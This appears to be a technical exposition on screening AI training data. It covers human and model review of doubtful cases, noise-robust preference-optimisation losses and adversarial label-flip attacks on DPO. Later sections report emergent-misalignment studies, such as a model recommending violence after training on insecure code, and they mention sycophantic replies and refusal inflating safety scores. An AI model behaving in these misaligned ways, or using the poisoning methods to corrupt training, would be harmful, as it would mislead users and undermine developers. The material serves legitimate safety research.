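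Character often depends on how an assistant reached an answer, which seems to be harder to judge than the answer itself. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compared an automatic verifier with human labels and consistently found less agreement about an agent's process than about its outcome. Reviewers in a tiered system also see only the hard cases. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) collected three to five human judgements on pairs of chatbot responses. An average of 90% of people sided with the majority on pairs that the automatic judges were confident about, compared with 82% on pairs that the judges declined to decide. A reviewer's accuracy on a random sample is therefore likely to be higher than their accuracy on the uncertain cases.

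### Matching cases to reviewers

Chow's rule applies the same penalty for declining to every case, but reviewers are better at some cases than others. Learning to defer accounts for this by training a classifier to choose which cases to hand over, using records of how the reviewer performed on similar ones. The classifier can keep a doubtful case if the reviewer would probably do no better.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, tested learned deferral on photographs of 100 kinds of object. Their simulated expert was right 94% of the time on some kinds and guessed at random on the rest. When the expert knew 30 to 90 of the kinds, learned deferral was on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than handing over the cases with the lowest confidence. Outside that range the two methods did about equally well. A later version by Montreuil,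 Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, also chooses what information each expert should receive and accounts for the fees for the expert and the information. In screening, a developer could use such a method to send doubtful medical chats to a clinician and doubtful code to an engineer.

Sending the cases a model is least confident about to people can fail when people find the same cases hard. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared more than 420 paid participants with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. On the questions where the model was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and the participants were right 28.4% of the time. The best rule for choosing between the two raised overall accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to detect reliably.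 In the three datasets about deception, the model's confidence was unrelated to whether it was right, so no confidence cutoff could have picked out its mistakes.

The participants were not experts, and trained reviewers might do better. They also relied on the model when they could see its suggestions. Showing them its two most likely answers helped significantly on questions the model answered correctly, but not on those it got wrong. A developer should therefore probably ask reviewers for a judgement before showing them the classifier's score.

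### When reviewers run out of time

A developer who can't review the whole middle band needs a rule for the rest. Suppose perfect reviewers have time for only 500 of the 2,000 examples in the 0.40 group. Those reviews add 25 points. The total is 92,185 if the developer discards the other 1,500 examples and 87,085 if the developer keeps them.

The right fallback for an unreviewed example is what the developer would have done without review, which is to discard it if its score is above $v/(v+h)$ and keep it if the score is below. Discarding is better for ordinary examples that score 0.40. For fictional dialogue worth 10 points per clean example, the cutoff is 0.50, and keeping the 1,500 unreviewed examples adds 3,000 points. A single fallback for the whole band would be wrong for one of these two kinds of data.

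The fallback is especially important in reinforcement learning. A model produces thousands of rollouts during training, and no update can run until its rollouts are scored. People can review a few rollouts afterwards, but a second check that affects the update usually has to come from another model.

### Escalating to a stronger model

A stronger model can also review examples much more cheaply than a person. If a review costs 0.05 points instead of 0.55, the band widens to 0.005 through 0.95. Perfect review of the three upper groups would raise the invented dataset's total to 96,600. With 10% errors, the best policy is to review the 0.05 and 0.40 groups and discard the top one, for a total of about 94,475. Most of the gain comes from the 0.05 group, where a perfect review prevents an average of 0.5 points of harm per example. That is slightly less than a person's review costs but ten times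 what the model's review costs. This calculation assumes that the stronger model's mistakes are unrelated to the first classifier's.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested escalation from JEV, a cheap judge that returns probabilities without written reasoning, to GPT-6. JEV costs 0.36% as much as GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs of responses, JEV passed the 31% about which it was least confident to GPT-6. The combination was 93.4% accurate, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. It could beat GPT-6 alone because the two judges make different mistakes.

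The savings were smaller on harder data. On pairs that required mathematics, coding or logical reasoning, JEV had to escalate 65% of cases, and on two new sets of questions it escalated 74% to match GPT-6's accuracy. Escalation also can't fix errors that both judges make, and 15 of JEV's 75 errors on the reasoning-heavy pairs were of this kind. On free-form responses with no reference text to check against, JEV and two other judges agreed with human labels only 54 to 56% of the time, yet their average confidence was above 90%. This is the most worrying result for screening, because a developer who screens for honesty will often have no reference text either.

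The method can also work during training. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, used a small preference model to compare a language model's responses and sent uncertain comparisons to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. A comparison may be uncertain because it is unlike anything in the preference model's training data or because people disagree about it. Only the first kind of uncertainty triggered escalation, because a stronger judge can't settle a real difference of opinion. With about 18% of comparisons escalated, the trained model won 29.8% of its matches on a test of difficult requests, compared with 28.5% when a similar number were escalated at random and 28.1% when none were. The differences are small, and the tests measured helpfulness.

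Some methods come with statistical guarantees. Jung and colleagues used 500 comparisons with human labels to set the confidence each judge needs before the system accepts its verdict. They started from a strict threshold and relaxed it only while a cautious upper estimate of the error rate stayed within the target. For a target of 80% agreement with people, their sequence of judges decided 78% of the comparisons, at about a fifth of the cost of using GPT-4 for all of them, and left the rest undecided. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a step in which an uncertain judge looks up evidence, and passes the case to a person only if the judge is still uncertain.

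Cautiously set thresholds meet their targets more often. When Jung and colleagues relied on the observed error rate alone, GPT-4 met a target of 85% agreement in 54% of trials, compared with 91% for their full method. Kim, Catheland and Ailamaki (2026), in *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering*, found the same problem when a system answered a yes-or-no question about each of 10,000 documents, a task that closely resembles screening. Their method sent 16 to 21% of documents to a large model and reached 90% accuracy on 57 of 60 questions. On a subset of 17 questions, it met the target on 16, while thresholds based on the observed error rate met it on 12. A more cautious method met it on all 17 but took about 10% longer.

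However, a judge can meet a guarantee of overall accuracy and still miss rare flaws. If 2% of examples are flawed, a judge that passes everything is 98% accurate. For screening, the developer should set the target for the share of passed examples that are flawed. These guarantees also depend on the labelled examples resembling the data to be screened, and they measure agreement with the labels, which may be wrong. If the labellers consistently miss one kind of deception, a judge can miss it too and still meet the guarantee.

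### Auditing what passes

If reviewers judge every example in the 0.40 group correctly, they save the clean ones that the developer would otherwise discard, but they don't find any of the 440 flawed examples that the cutoff missed. In the main test by Li and colleagues, JEV made 15% of its errors with enough confidence to avoid escalation. A classifier with patterned errors can miss a particular kind of flaw altogether, in which case nearly all examples with that flaw will pass without human review.

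To estimate how many flawed examples have passed, the developer needs to review a random sample of the passed examples, whatever their scores. In the invented dataset, 440 of the 97,000 passed examples are flawed, or 0.45%. A random sample of 1,000 would contain four or five of them, and the resulting estimate of the total would have a standard error of about 206 examples. If the reviewers found none, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the passed examples, or about 290, were flawed.

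The scores can make the audit more efficient. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends collecting cheap automatic ratings for every example and expert ratings for a designed subsample, and calculating how many expert ratings are needed. If the developer draws about 350 of the 1,000 examples from the 0.05 group and 650 from the 0.001 group, the standard error drops to about 138. Most of the sample should still come from the 0.001 group, which is so large that a small error in its estimated rate corresponds to many missed flaws.

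At 0.55 points per review, the audit costs 550 points, more than five times what perfect review of the 0.40 group gains. It can still be worth the money, because it may show that the scores are wrong. If 10% of the 0.05 group turned out flawed, perfect review of the group would be worth 3,150 points more than keeping it without review.

Reviewer errors can distort an audit badly, because nearly all the examples in it are clean. A reviewer who misjudges 10% of them would report about 104 flaws in a sample that contains four or five. The developer would then conclude that the classifier had missed about 10,000 flawed examples, when it had missed 440. A second reviewer should therefore check every reported flaw, which adds only about 100 reviews to the original 1,000.

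## Preference objectives that allow for wrong labels

Several losses for preference pairs account for wrong labels without a reviewer having to correct each one. The developer only needs to know how often labels are wrong, perhaps from an audit, and puts that rate into the loss. These losses work well when the errors are random reversals, in which the worse response is labeled "chosen". Pairs built from screening scores seldom have such errors. In the invented dataset, only about 0.2% of these pairs are in the wrong order, but 48% contain two clean examples, for which neither order is right.

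### Direct preference optimisation

Early work on preference data trained a reward model on the pairs, then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. It compares the model with a frozen copy from before preference training, called the reference model. For a prompt $x$ with a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the margin is

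$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is a response's probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the reference model, and $\beta$ is a constant. The margin is positive if training has favoured the chosen response over the rejected one. The loss on the pair is

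$$\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-m)}.$$

$\sigma(m)$ is the model's implied probability that the chosen response is better. Training starts at $m=0$, where $\sigma(m)$ is 0.5. If $\beta$ is 0.1, doubling the probability of the chosen response and halving that of the rejected one gives a margin of only 0.14 and raises $\sigma(m)$ to 0.53. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the model has to move from the reference to reach a given margin.

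In DPO, each pair pushes its margin $m$ up with a strength of $1-\sigma(m)$, which is 0.5 at the start, 0.2 at a margin of $\log 4$ (about 1.39), and 0.05 at a margin of 3. A reversed pair pushes the model towards the worse response, and its push gets stronger as the model learns the right order from other pairs. Once the model favours the better response by a margin of 3, the reversed pair has a margin of −3 and a strength of 0.95. DPO therefore makes its largest updates on the pairs that contradict what the model has learned from the rest, and many of those pairs have wrong labels.

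### Correcting for a known flip rate

Suppose that a share $e$ of the pairs, less than half, are in the wrong order, and that every pair had the same chance of being flipped. Label smoothing, which Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO (cDPO), mixes the loss with its reverse:

$$\ell_{\text{cDPO}}(m) = (1-e)\,\ell(m) + e\,\ell(-m).$$

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, objected that this loss is biased: averaged over the random flips, it does not equal the loss on correct labels. Their own version, robust DPO (rDPO), subtracts the reverse and rescales:

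$$\ell_{\text{rDPO}}(m) = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(m) - e\,\ell(-m)}{1-2e}.$$

The proof that rDPO is unbiased takes a few lines. Let $m$ be the margin for the true order. With probability $1-e$ the label is right, and the loss is the expression above. With probability $e$ the label is wrong, so $m$ and $-m$ change places. The average is

$$\frac{(1-e)^2\,\ell(m) - e(1-e)\,\ell(-m) + e(1-e)\,\ell(-m) - e^2\,\ell(m)}{1-2e}.$$

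The two middle terms cancel, leaving $\ell(m)$ multiplied by $(1-e)^2 - e^2$. This factor equals $1-2e$, so the fraction reduces to $\ell(m)$, the loss on the correct label.

With $e = 0.2$, cDPO gives the observed order a weight of 0.8 and the reverse a weight of 0.2, while rDPO gives them 1.33 and −0.33. For a pair with a true margin of 1, the ordinary loss is 0.313 if the label is right and 1.313 if it is wrong.

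| Loss at a true margin of 1 | Right label | Wrong label | Average with 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.513 |
| cDPO | 0.513 | 1.113 | 0.633 |
| rDPO | −0.020 | 1.647 | 0.313 |

Only the rDPO average matches the 0.313 that correct labels would give. The cDPO average is further from 0.313 than the average for uncorrected DPO.

### Where the pull stops

The two corrections change a pair's pull in opposite directions. Under cDPO the pull is $1-\sigma(m)-e$, and under rDPO it is

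$$1-\sigma(m)+\frac{e}{1-2e}.$$

| Margin | DPO | cDPO, $e=0.2$ | rDPO, $e=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 |

cDPO increases the margin only up to $\log 4$, where $\sigma$ is 0.8, and reduces larger margins. rDPO keeps increasing the margin, and the magnitude of its gradient with respect to the margin never falls below one third. Its loss has no lower bound, since it is roughly $-m/3$ for large margins $m$.

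These figures describe a single pair. The comparison changes if many similar pairs share one margin and a fifth of them are reversed but can't be distinguished from the rest. The reversed pairs then cancel part of the pull of the others. Under plain DPO, the net pull towards the right order is $0.8-\sigma(m)$, so training stops at a margin of $\log 4$. Under cDPO, it is $0.68-\sigma(m)$, and training stops at a margin of 0.75. Under rDPO, it is $1-\sigma(m)$, exactly what plain DPO would give on correct labels. The random flips already lower the margin at which training stops, and cDPO lowers it further instead of correcting for them.

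That caution is useful if the model is large enough to memorise individual pairs, because a reversed pair then acquires its own margin. Plain DPO pushes that margin in the wrong direction indefinitely, though ever more weakly. rDPO does the same, but the magnitude of its gradient never falls below one third. cDPO stops pushing once the margin reaches $\log 4$.

### The original guarantees

Chowdhury and colleagues proved that randomly flipping labels at a rate $e$ multiplies the bound on rDPO's error by $1/(1-2e)$. To match training on clean labels, rDPO needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs, or 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. The result for the model's final reward applies to policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features, up to a normalising term, and it requires that the starting model's responses cover those features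 well. The proofs also assume that the flip rate is known. The researchers suggest that, in practice, developers tune it on held-out data.

In the main experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues, GPT-2 Large, a small early language model, wrote four continuations of each film review opening, and a sentiment classifier picked the more positive one in each pair. The researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, then flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 training steps, rDPO had an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on the unflipped labels. With the flipped labels, plain DPO had an average reward of 0.88 and cDPO 0.83.

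That order follows from the arithmetic of shared margins. With 40% flips, plain DPO stops at a margin of 0.41, but cDPO stops at 0.08, so it hardly trains the model. Label smoothing did better when used to train a separate reward model for reinforcement learning. The final reward was 0.87, compared with 0.78 without any correction and 0.94 with the unbiased correction.

In a more realistic test, Llama-2-7B was trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, where the true flip rate was unknown. Of four assumed flip rates, 10% worked best, but this doesn't establish that a tenth of the labels were reversed, because a larger assumed rate $e$ also makes training more forceful. Relative to the model before preference training, the win rate improved by 51% with rDPO, 46% with DPO and 39% with cDPO, which supports rDPO.

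### A probability for each pair

Using one flip rate for a whole dataset discards much of the information a classifier can provide about individual pairs. Soft preference labels give each pair its own probability $q$ that the chosen response is better. The simplest way to use them is to replace $1-e$ in the cDPO loss with $q$. Each pair's loss then reaches its minimum at a margin of $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is 2.94 for $q=0.95$ and 0.41 for $q=0.6$.

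*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes a different use. Instead of mixing two losses, it takes a weighted geometric average of the two responses' probabilities on each side of the comparison. After the logarithm, this amounts to shrinking the margin:

$$\ell\big((2q-1)\,m\big).$$

In the geometric version, a pair whose label is certain keeps its full margin, and a pair with $q=0.5$ has no effect on training because its loss is constant. With $q=0.8$ and a margin of 0, both methods increase the margin, with a gradient of magnitude 0.30. At a margin of 3, linear mixing reduces the margin, with a gradient of magnitude 0.15, while the geometric version still increases it, with a gradient of magnitude 0.09.

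In the experiments, soft labels with geometric averaging consistently beat both ordinary binary labels and linear mixing. The proposed explanation is that linear mixing makes the model better at reproducing the preference probabilities but worse at writing good responses. A model can write well without preferring one response to another by exactly 4 to 1. For screening, soft labels, like probability weights, are only as good as the classifier's calibration.

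Errors in graded scores may also matter more than whole reversals. In *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm*, Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues (2025) use responses whose segments are each scored from 0 to 4 on qualities such as correctness and safety. They argue that annotators don't swap entire responses in practice, and model the noise as a small error that lowers the chosen response's scores and raises the rejected one's. They assert this about annotators without measuring it, but the claim fits a classifier fairly well. A small scoring error can reverse a pair scored 0.28 and 0.32 but has little effect on one scored 0.02 and 0.90.

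### Limiting the influence of suspect pairs

A developer without a flip rate or soft labels can use the model's margins as evidence of which labels are wrong. Dr. DPO (Wu et al., 2025) weights each pair by $\exp(-\ell(m)/\beta')$, where $\beta'$ is a constant. When $\beta'$ is 1, the weight is $\sigma(m)$, so a pair with a margin of −3 has a twentieth of the weight of a pair with a margin of 3. This counteracts DPO's tendency to make its largest updates on pairs whose labels contradict the model. However, a correctly labeled pair can also have a low margin if it is hard to learn.

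*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines two milder steps. After the first 30% of training, it finds the few pairs in each batch with the most negative margins and mixes in the reverse loss, as cDPO does for every pair. The average mixing weight in a batch can't exceed 0.3. The method then moves the top 30% of losses in the batch part of the way down towards the threshold, so hard examples still contribute but can't dominate an update. Limiting large losses alone helped more than mixing alone.

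The method was tested on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, with 0, 10, 20 or 30% of the labels flipped at random. The tests used Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. One language model judged which responses were better, and another judged which were unsafe.

| Method | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 30% flips | Unsafe, no flips | Unsafe, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2% | 41.8% | 57.1% | 69.1% |
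| cDPO | 45.3% | 42.7% | 60.3% | 71.3% |
| rDPO | 46.5% | 43.0% | 57.8% | 65.7% |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4% | 52.9% | 17.0% | 32.0% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 55.1% | 13.0% | 22.1% |

CompassDPO came first at every flip rate, and its win rate fell by less than two points for each additional 10% of labels flipped. But it already had most of its lead with no labels flipped. As the flip rate rose from 0 to 30%, its win rate fell by 4.8 points, compared with 2.4 for DPO, which had gained little from training. The method seems to be a better way to train on this dataset even without flips, so its tolerance of them explains only part of the result. Liu and colleagues also note that it does nothing specific to prevent a model from refusing harmless requests, and refusing more often is an easy way to lower the share of unsafe responses.

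Their results on larger models suggest that rDPO can help even when flips are rare because it trains the model harder. With no added flips, Llama-3-8B reached a win rate of 59.5% with cDPO, 69.2% with DPO and 82.1% with rDPO. This order matches how strongly each method pushes the model toward the labeled preference, from weakest to strongest. The original labels probably contain some reversals, but those seem less likely to explain a gap this wide.

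### Flips chosen to do damage

Random label flips partly cancel one another. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) examines what happens when an adversary chooses which labels to flip. It studies a much simpler system than a language model, in which a fixed network turns each response into 384 numbers and DPO learns only how to weight them. In this system, flipping a pair's label shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount, proportional to the distance between the two responses' numbers. A developer can therefore calculate before training how much damage each flip could do.

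The first defence, Trim-K, removes the $K$ pairs whose labels would do the most damage if flipped, whether or not anyone has flipped them. A softer version keeps those pairs at reduced weight. In the main experiment, the weights rose smoothly from 0.09 for the most dangerous pair to nearly 1 for the 48,000th. Either defence can be combined with regularisation, a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

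They flipped the labels on 48,000 of 160,000 pairs from a dataset of Reddit posts, choosing the pairs in three ways: at random, by picking the most damaging pairs, and by picking pairs that together steer the model towards a target. They then measured how far the resulting model was from one trained with DPO on the correct labels. The table gives this distance as a KL divergence, where 0 means identical.

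| Method | Random flips | Most damaging pairs | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with regularisation | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with regularisation | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

rDPO cut the distance to a quarter of DPO's when the flips were random, but its distance was nearly four times DPO's when they were targeted, even though it had the correct flip rate. At a flip rate of 30%, rDPO adds 0.75 to every pair's weight in the gradient, whether the label is right or wrong. On average, this addition exactly offsets the effect of random flips, but it amplifies the effect of flips that all push in one direction.

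Trim-K worked extremely well when the adversary flipped exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes. Targeted flips overlapped with those pairs by only 42%, and against them trimming alone did slightly worse than no defence. Most of the protection against targeted flips came from regularisation. Regularisation constrains the model whether or not the labels are correct, which is a drawback when they are. With no flips, regularised DPO was 0.069 away from ordinary DPO.

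At small flip rates, regularisation does more harm than good. In a second experiment on three datasets of 6,000 pairs each, Yang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in a targeted way. Every regularised method ended up at least roughly twice as far from the clean result as undefended DPO. The regularised methods beat undefended DPO on all three datasets only at flip rates of 20% and 30%.

Dr. DPO did well in the tests by Liu and colleagues but badly here, even with random flips. Their tests measured safety, while the test here measured distance from the model that DPO produces with clean labels. A model much safer than that one would score well on safety but poorly on distance. The systems also differ greatly in size. The table is therefore evidence of how each correction responds to different kinds of flip, not a ranking for language models.

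### When demonstrations and comparisons are both unreliable

These methods all try to repair preference training, but *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) suggests using the comparisons for something else. The researchers simulated poor supervision by having a small model write the demonstrations and a small classifier choose between responses. They then trained a larger model on the demonstrations, followed by DPO on the comparisons. Training on the flawed demonstrations made the larger model better than the small one, but DPO added little or nothing, and it made the model worse on some tasks.

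DPO helped when a perfect judge made the comparisons. With a poor judge, training with a small $\beta$ moved the model far towards the judge's mistakes. A large $\beta$ prevented this but also kept the model too close to its starting point to unlearn the errors in the demonstrations.

Their alternative, iterative label refinement, changes the demonstrations. It splits them in half and trains a model on each half. Each model then writes new responses to the prompts in the half it hasn't seen, because on familiar prompts it would tend to repeat the mistakes in its training data. A new response replaces the old one if the judge prefers it. At most 15% of the demonstrations change in one round, starting with those on which the judge is most confident. Finally, a fresh copy of the original model trains on the revised set. The set improves as long as the judge picks the better response more than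 half the time.

On school mathematics problems, with a 2-billion-parameter model supervising one of 7 billion, accuracy over four rounds was as follows.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| cDPO | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| rDPO | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| Label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

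Here the cautious correction beat the unbiased one, which had done better with random flips. Ye and colleagues suggest that the judge's errors were systematic, which breaks the assumption behind both corrections. If so, rDPO's stronger correction would do more harm, as it did with targeted flips.

Refinement also beat DPO on database queries, on a mix of ordinary and unsafe instructions, and in a study in which people had 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. The comparisons were necessary, as accuracy fell on every task when new responses replaced old ones without anyone or anything comparing them.

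A developer could use screening scores in the same way, replacing a flagged demonstration only when a new response to the same prompt scores lower. Unlike discarding, this keeps the prompt in the dataset. A false alarm also does less harm than a mistaken negative label would, because it only swaps one clean response for another that is probably clean. But Ye and colleagues didn't test the method on character, and a trait that the classifier can't detect would remain after every round.

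### Ties and reversals in screened data

To use DPO for screening, a developer has to turn scores into pairs. The crudest way is to pair each flagged example, as the rejected side, with a randomly drawn unflagged example as the chosen side. With the cutoff at 0.3, the invented dataset has 3,000 flagged examples, of which 52% are flawed, and 97,000 unflagged examples, of which 0.45% are flawed. Each side of a pair can be flawed or not, so there are four kinds of pair, and multiplying the shares for the two sides gives the frequency of each kind.

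| Rejected example | Chosen example | Order | Share | Pairs out of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Clean | Correct | 51.8% | 1,553 |
| Clean | Clean | Tie | 47.8% | 1,433 |
| Flawed | Flawed | Tie | 0.24% | 7 |
| Clean | Flawed | Reversed | 0.22% | 7 |

A reversal requires both a false alarm on one example and a miss on the other, while a tie between clean examples requires only the false alarm. Among the pairs that have a right order, the flip rate is 0.4%. At that rate, rDPO adds 0.004 to each pair's gradient weight, and its loss is practically the same as plain DPO's. The flip corrections address seven pairs and leave 1,433 unchanged.

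Each of these ties trains the model away from a clean example, like a mistaken penalty on a single rollout. False alarms tend to fall on the same kinds of example, such as fictional dialogue, so the ties don't cancel out as random flips would.

Treating ties as flips makes things worse. If a developer found by hand that 48% of the flagged examples were clean and entered 0.48 as the flip rate, rDPO would put weights of 13 on the observed order and −12 on its reverse, and its pull would never fall below 12. The bias of cDPO is an advantage here because it at least limits how far a tie can push the model. Even with $e$ set to 0.24, which counts each tie as half a flip, cDPO stops widening a tied pair's margin at about 1.15.

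Soft labels handle ties more sensibly. Let $p_r$ and $p_c$ be the scores of the rejected and chosen examples, and assume the classifier is calibrated and the two examples are independent. The pair has the correct order with probability $p_r(1-p_c)$ and the reverse order with probability $p_c(1-p_r)$. If a tie counts half towards each order, then

$$q = \frac{1 + p_r - p_c}{2}, \qquad 2q-1 = p_r - p_c.$$

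Geometric averaging would therefore multiply each margin by the difference between the two scores. At the start of training, plain DPO pulls against the flagged clean examples with a total force of 720 and against the flagged flawed ones with 780. These soft labels reduce the totals to about 330 and 445, so the clean examples' share of the force falls only from 48% to about 43%.

Counting ties in $q$ keeps it from overstating how certain a pair's order is. For a rejected example scored 0.40 and a chosen one scored 0.05, there is a 57% chance that both are clean, and the formula gives 0.675. A developer who ignored ties and calculated only which order is more likely when exactly one example is flawed would get 0.93 and treat the pair as nearly certain.

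Dropping the near-ties is simpler. If the developer keeps only pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.5, every rejected example comes from the 0.76 group. Of the 1,000 pairs that remain, about 757 are in the correct order, 239 are ties between clean examples and one is reversed. This halves the share of ties but also discards half of the correctly ordered pairs. The result agrees with the earlier arithmetic for negative labels, where only the top group scored high enough to justify them.

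Ye and colleagues found that this kind of selection helped. After one round of DPO on the mathematics problems, accuracy was 32% with all the comparisons and 36% with only the 15% on which the judge was most confident. The film-review experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues had no near-ties left when they flipped the labels, so its success with rDPO is little evidence of how the method handles pairs in which the two sides are about equally good. Near-ties also caused trouble for CompassDPO when Liu and colleagues raised the mixing limit too far. They suspect that it then began to weaken pairs that were merely difficult or close.

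Another defect of random pairs is that the two examples answer different prompts. A developer can still calculate each half of the margin on its own prompt, but the model may then learn to favour one topic over another. The usual remedy is to sample several responses to each prompt and pair a flagged one with an unflagged one. This removes some false alarms, because the classifier will often flag every response to a prompt that calls for a liar's dialogue, leaving no unflagged response to pair. But reversals can become much more common, because a prompt that leads to one flawed response is likely to lead to others, and the classifier will miss some of them.

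This effect can be large. In the medical chat that Wong and colleagues built, the judge caught only 14% of the sycophantic replies, so about a third of the replies it left unflagged were sycophantic. If responses to one prompt resemble random draws from that chat, about 48% of pairs would be in the correct order, 9% would be reversed, 25% would be ties between two sycophantic replies, and 18% would be ties between two clean ones. Excluding ties, about 16% of pairs would be reversed, which is high enough for a correction to matter. Whether rDPO or cDPO is better then depends on whether the judge's misses are random.

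A developer can find out which of these situations applies by labelling a few hundred pairs by hand. With 200 pairs and a true reversal rate of 9%, the estimate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The labellers should judge each response separately as flawed or clean. If they only say which of the two is better, every tie is counted as a correct pair or a reversal, and the estimated flip rate will be far too high.

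## How much harm a few missed examples do

Every calculation on the invented dataset subtracts 10 points for each flawed example left in training, whether 90 remain or 2,000. In real models, harm may not rise in proportion to the number of flawed examples. A classifier that misses a fifth of them is good enough if harm grows slowly at first, but nearly useless if the first few cause most of it. Experiments on mixtures of good and bad data have found both patterns, mainly because they measured different things. Some newer training methods make the question less pressing by limiting what a model keeps from the examples the classifier missed.

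### Three shapes of harm

Let $n$ be the number of flawed examples left in training, counting an example with half weight as one half. The harm could grow with $n$ in at least three ways. Each is scaled so that all 2,000 flawed examples together subtract 20,000 points.

- Proportional: each flawed example subtracts 10 points, as before.
- Threshold: the first 1,000 do nothing, and each one after that subtracts 20 points.
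- Steep start: the harm is $21{,}000 \times \frac{n}{n+100}$, so the first 100 flawed examples do more damage than the other 1,900 combined.

| Policy | Flawed examples left | Total if proportional | Total with a threshold | Total with a steep start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 2,000 | 78,000 | 78,000 | 78,000 |
| Weight of $1-p$ | 1,085 | 86,070 | 95,220 | 77,690 |
| Cutoff at 1/11 | 440 | 92,160 | 96,560 | 79,450 |
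| Cutoff at 0.01 | 90 | 89,010 | 89,910 | 79,960 |

A threshold that discards half of the flawed examples prevents all the harm, and the stricter cutoff discards 6,650 clean examples with no added benefit. Probability weights do almost as well as the best cutoff.

When harm rises steeply with the first few flawed examples, halving the weight of every flawed example removes less than 5% of the harm. Probability weights do slightly worse than no screening at all, even without counting their tendency to lose effect in long training. The cutoff at 1/11 removes 78% of the flawed examples but only 14% of the harm, while the stricter cutoff removes about half of the harm. Recall, the share of flawed examples caught, therefore matters most, and a developer who can't get it very high gains little from screening. Rathi and Radford's medical filter behaved roughly like this, since the first labelling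 errors weakened it the most.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case of emergent misalignment is Betley and colleagues' model, which recommended violence after training on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes on prompts outside the training domain, excluding cases where the model has merely become less capable. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also produced it by training reasoning models with reinforcement learning.

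Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that a model can learn to write bad code without changing the rest of its behaviour, but only if training adds a penalty on other changes. General misalignment achieves a lower loss on the training data and is less affected by small disturbances to the model, so ordinary training tends to find it first.

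How far the misalignment spreads depends on the data. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful responses from one topic (medicine, finance or sport) and one task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising). Misalignment spread more readily to other topics than to other tasks, so a model trained on bad medical advice would be more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a misleading medical summary. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that some harmful examples cause more misalignment than others, and that the worst examples differ from model to model.

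### Mixing good and bad data

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law. Between 10% and 90% of the answers in each set were correct, and the rest were either obviously or subtly wrong. Wrong code did not affect the models' moral alignment, whatever its share of the set. In the other three domains, misalignment became noticeable only when more than 75% of the answers were wrong.

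The evidence that this is a threshold is weak. According to the paper's discussion, dangerous answers rise tenfold when just 10 to 25% of the data are wrong, but this contradicts the paper's own alignment results. The models always gave their most probable answer, which would hide misbehaviour that appears only a few times in a hundred. The result for entirely correct data came from the original GPT-4o, with no fine-tuning, so the comparison mixes the effect of wrong answers with that of fine-tuning itself.

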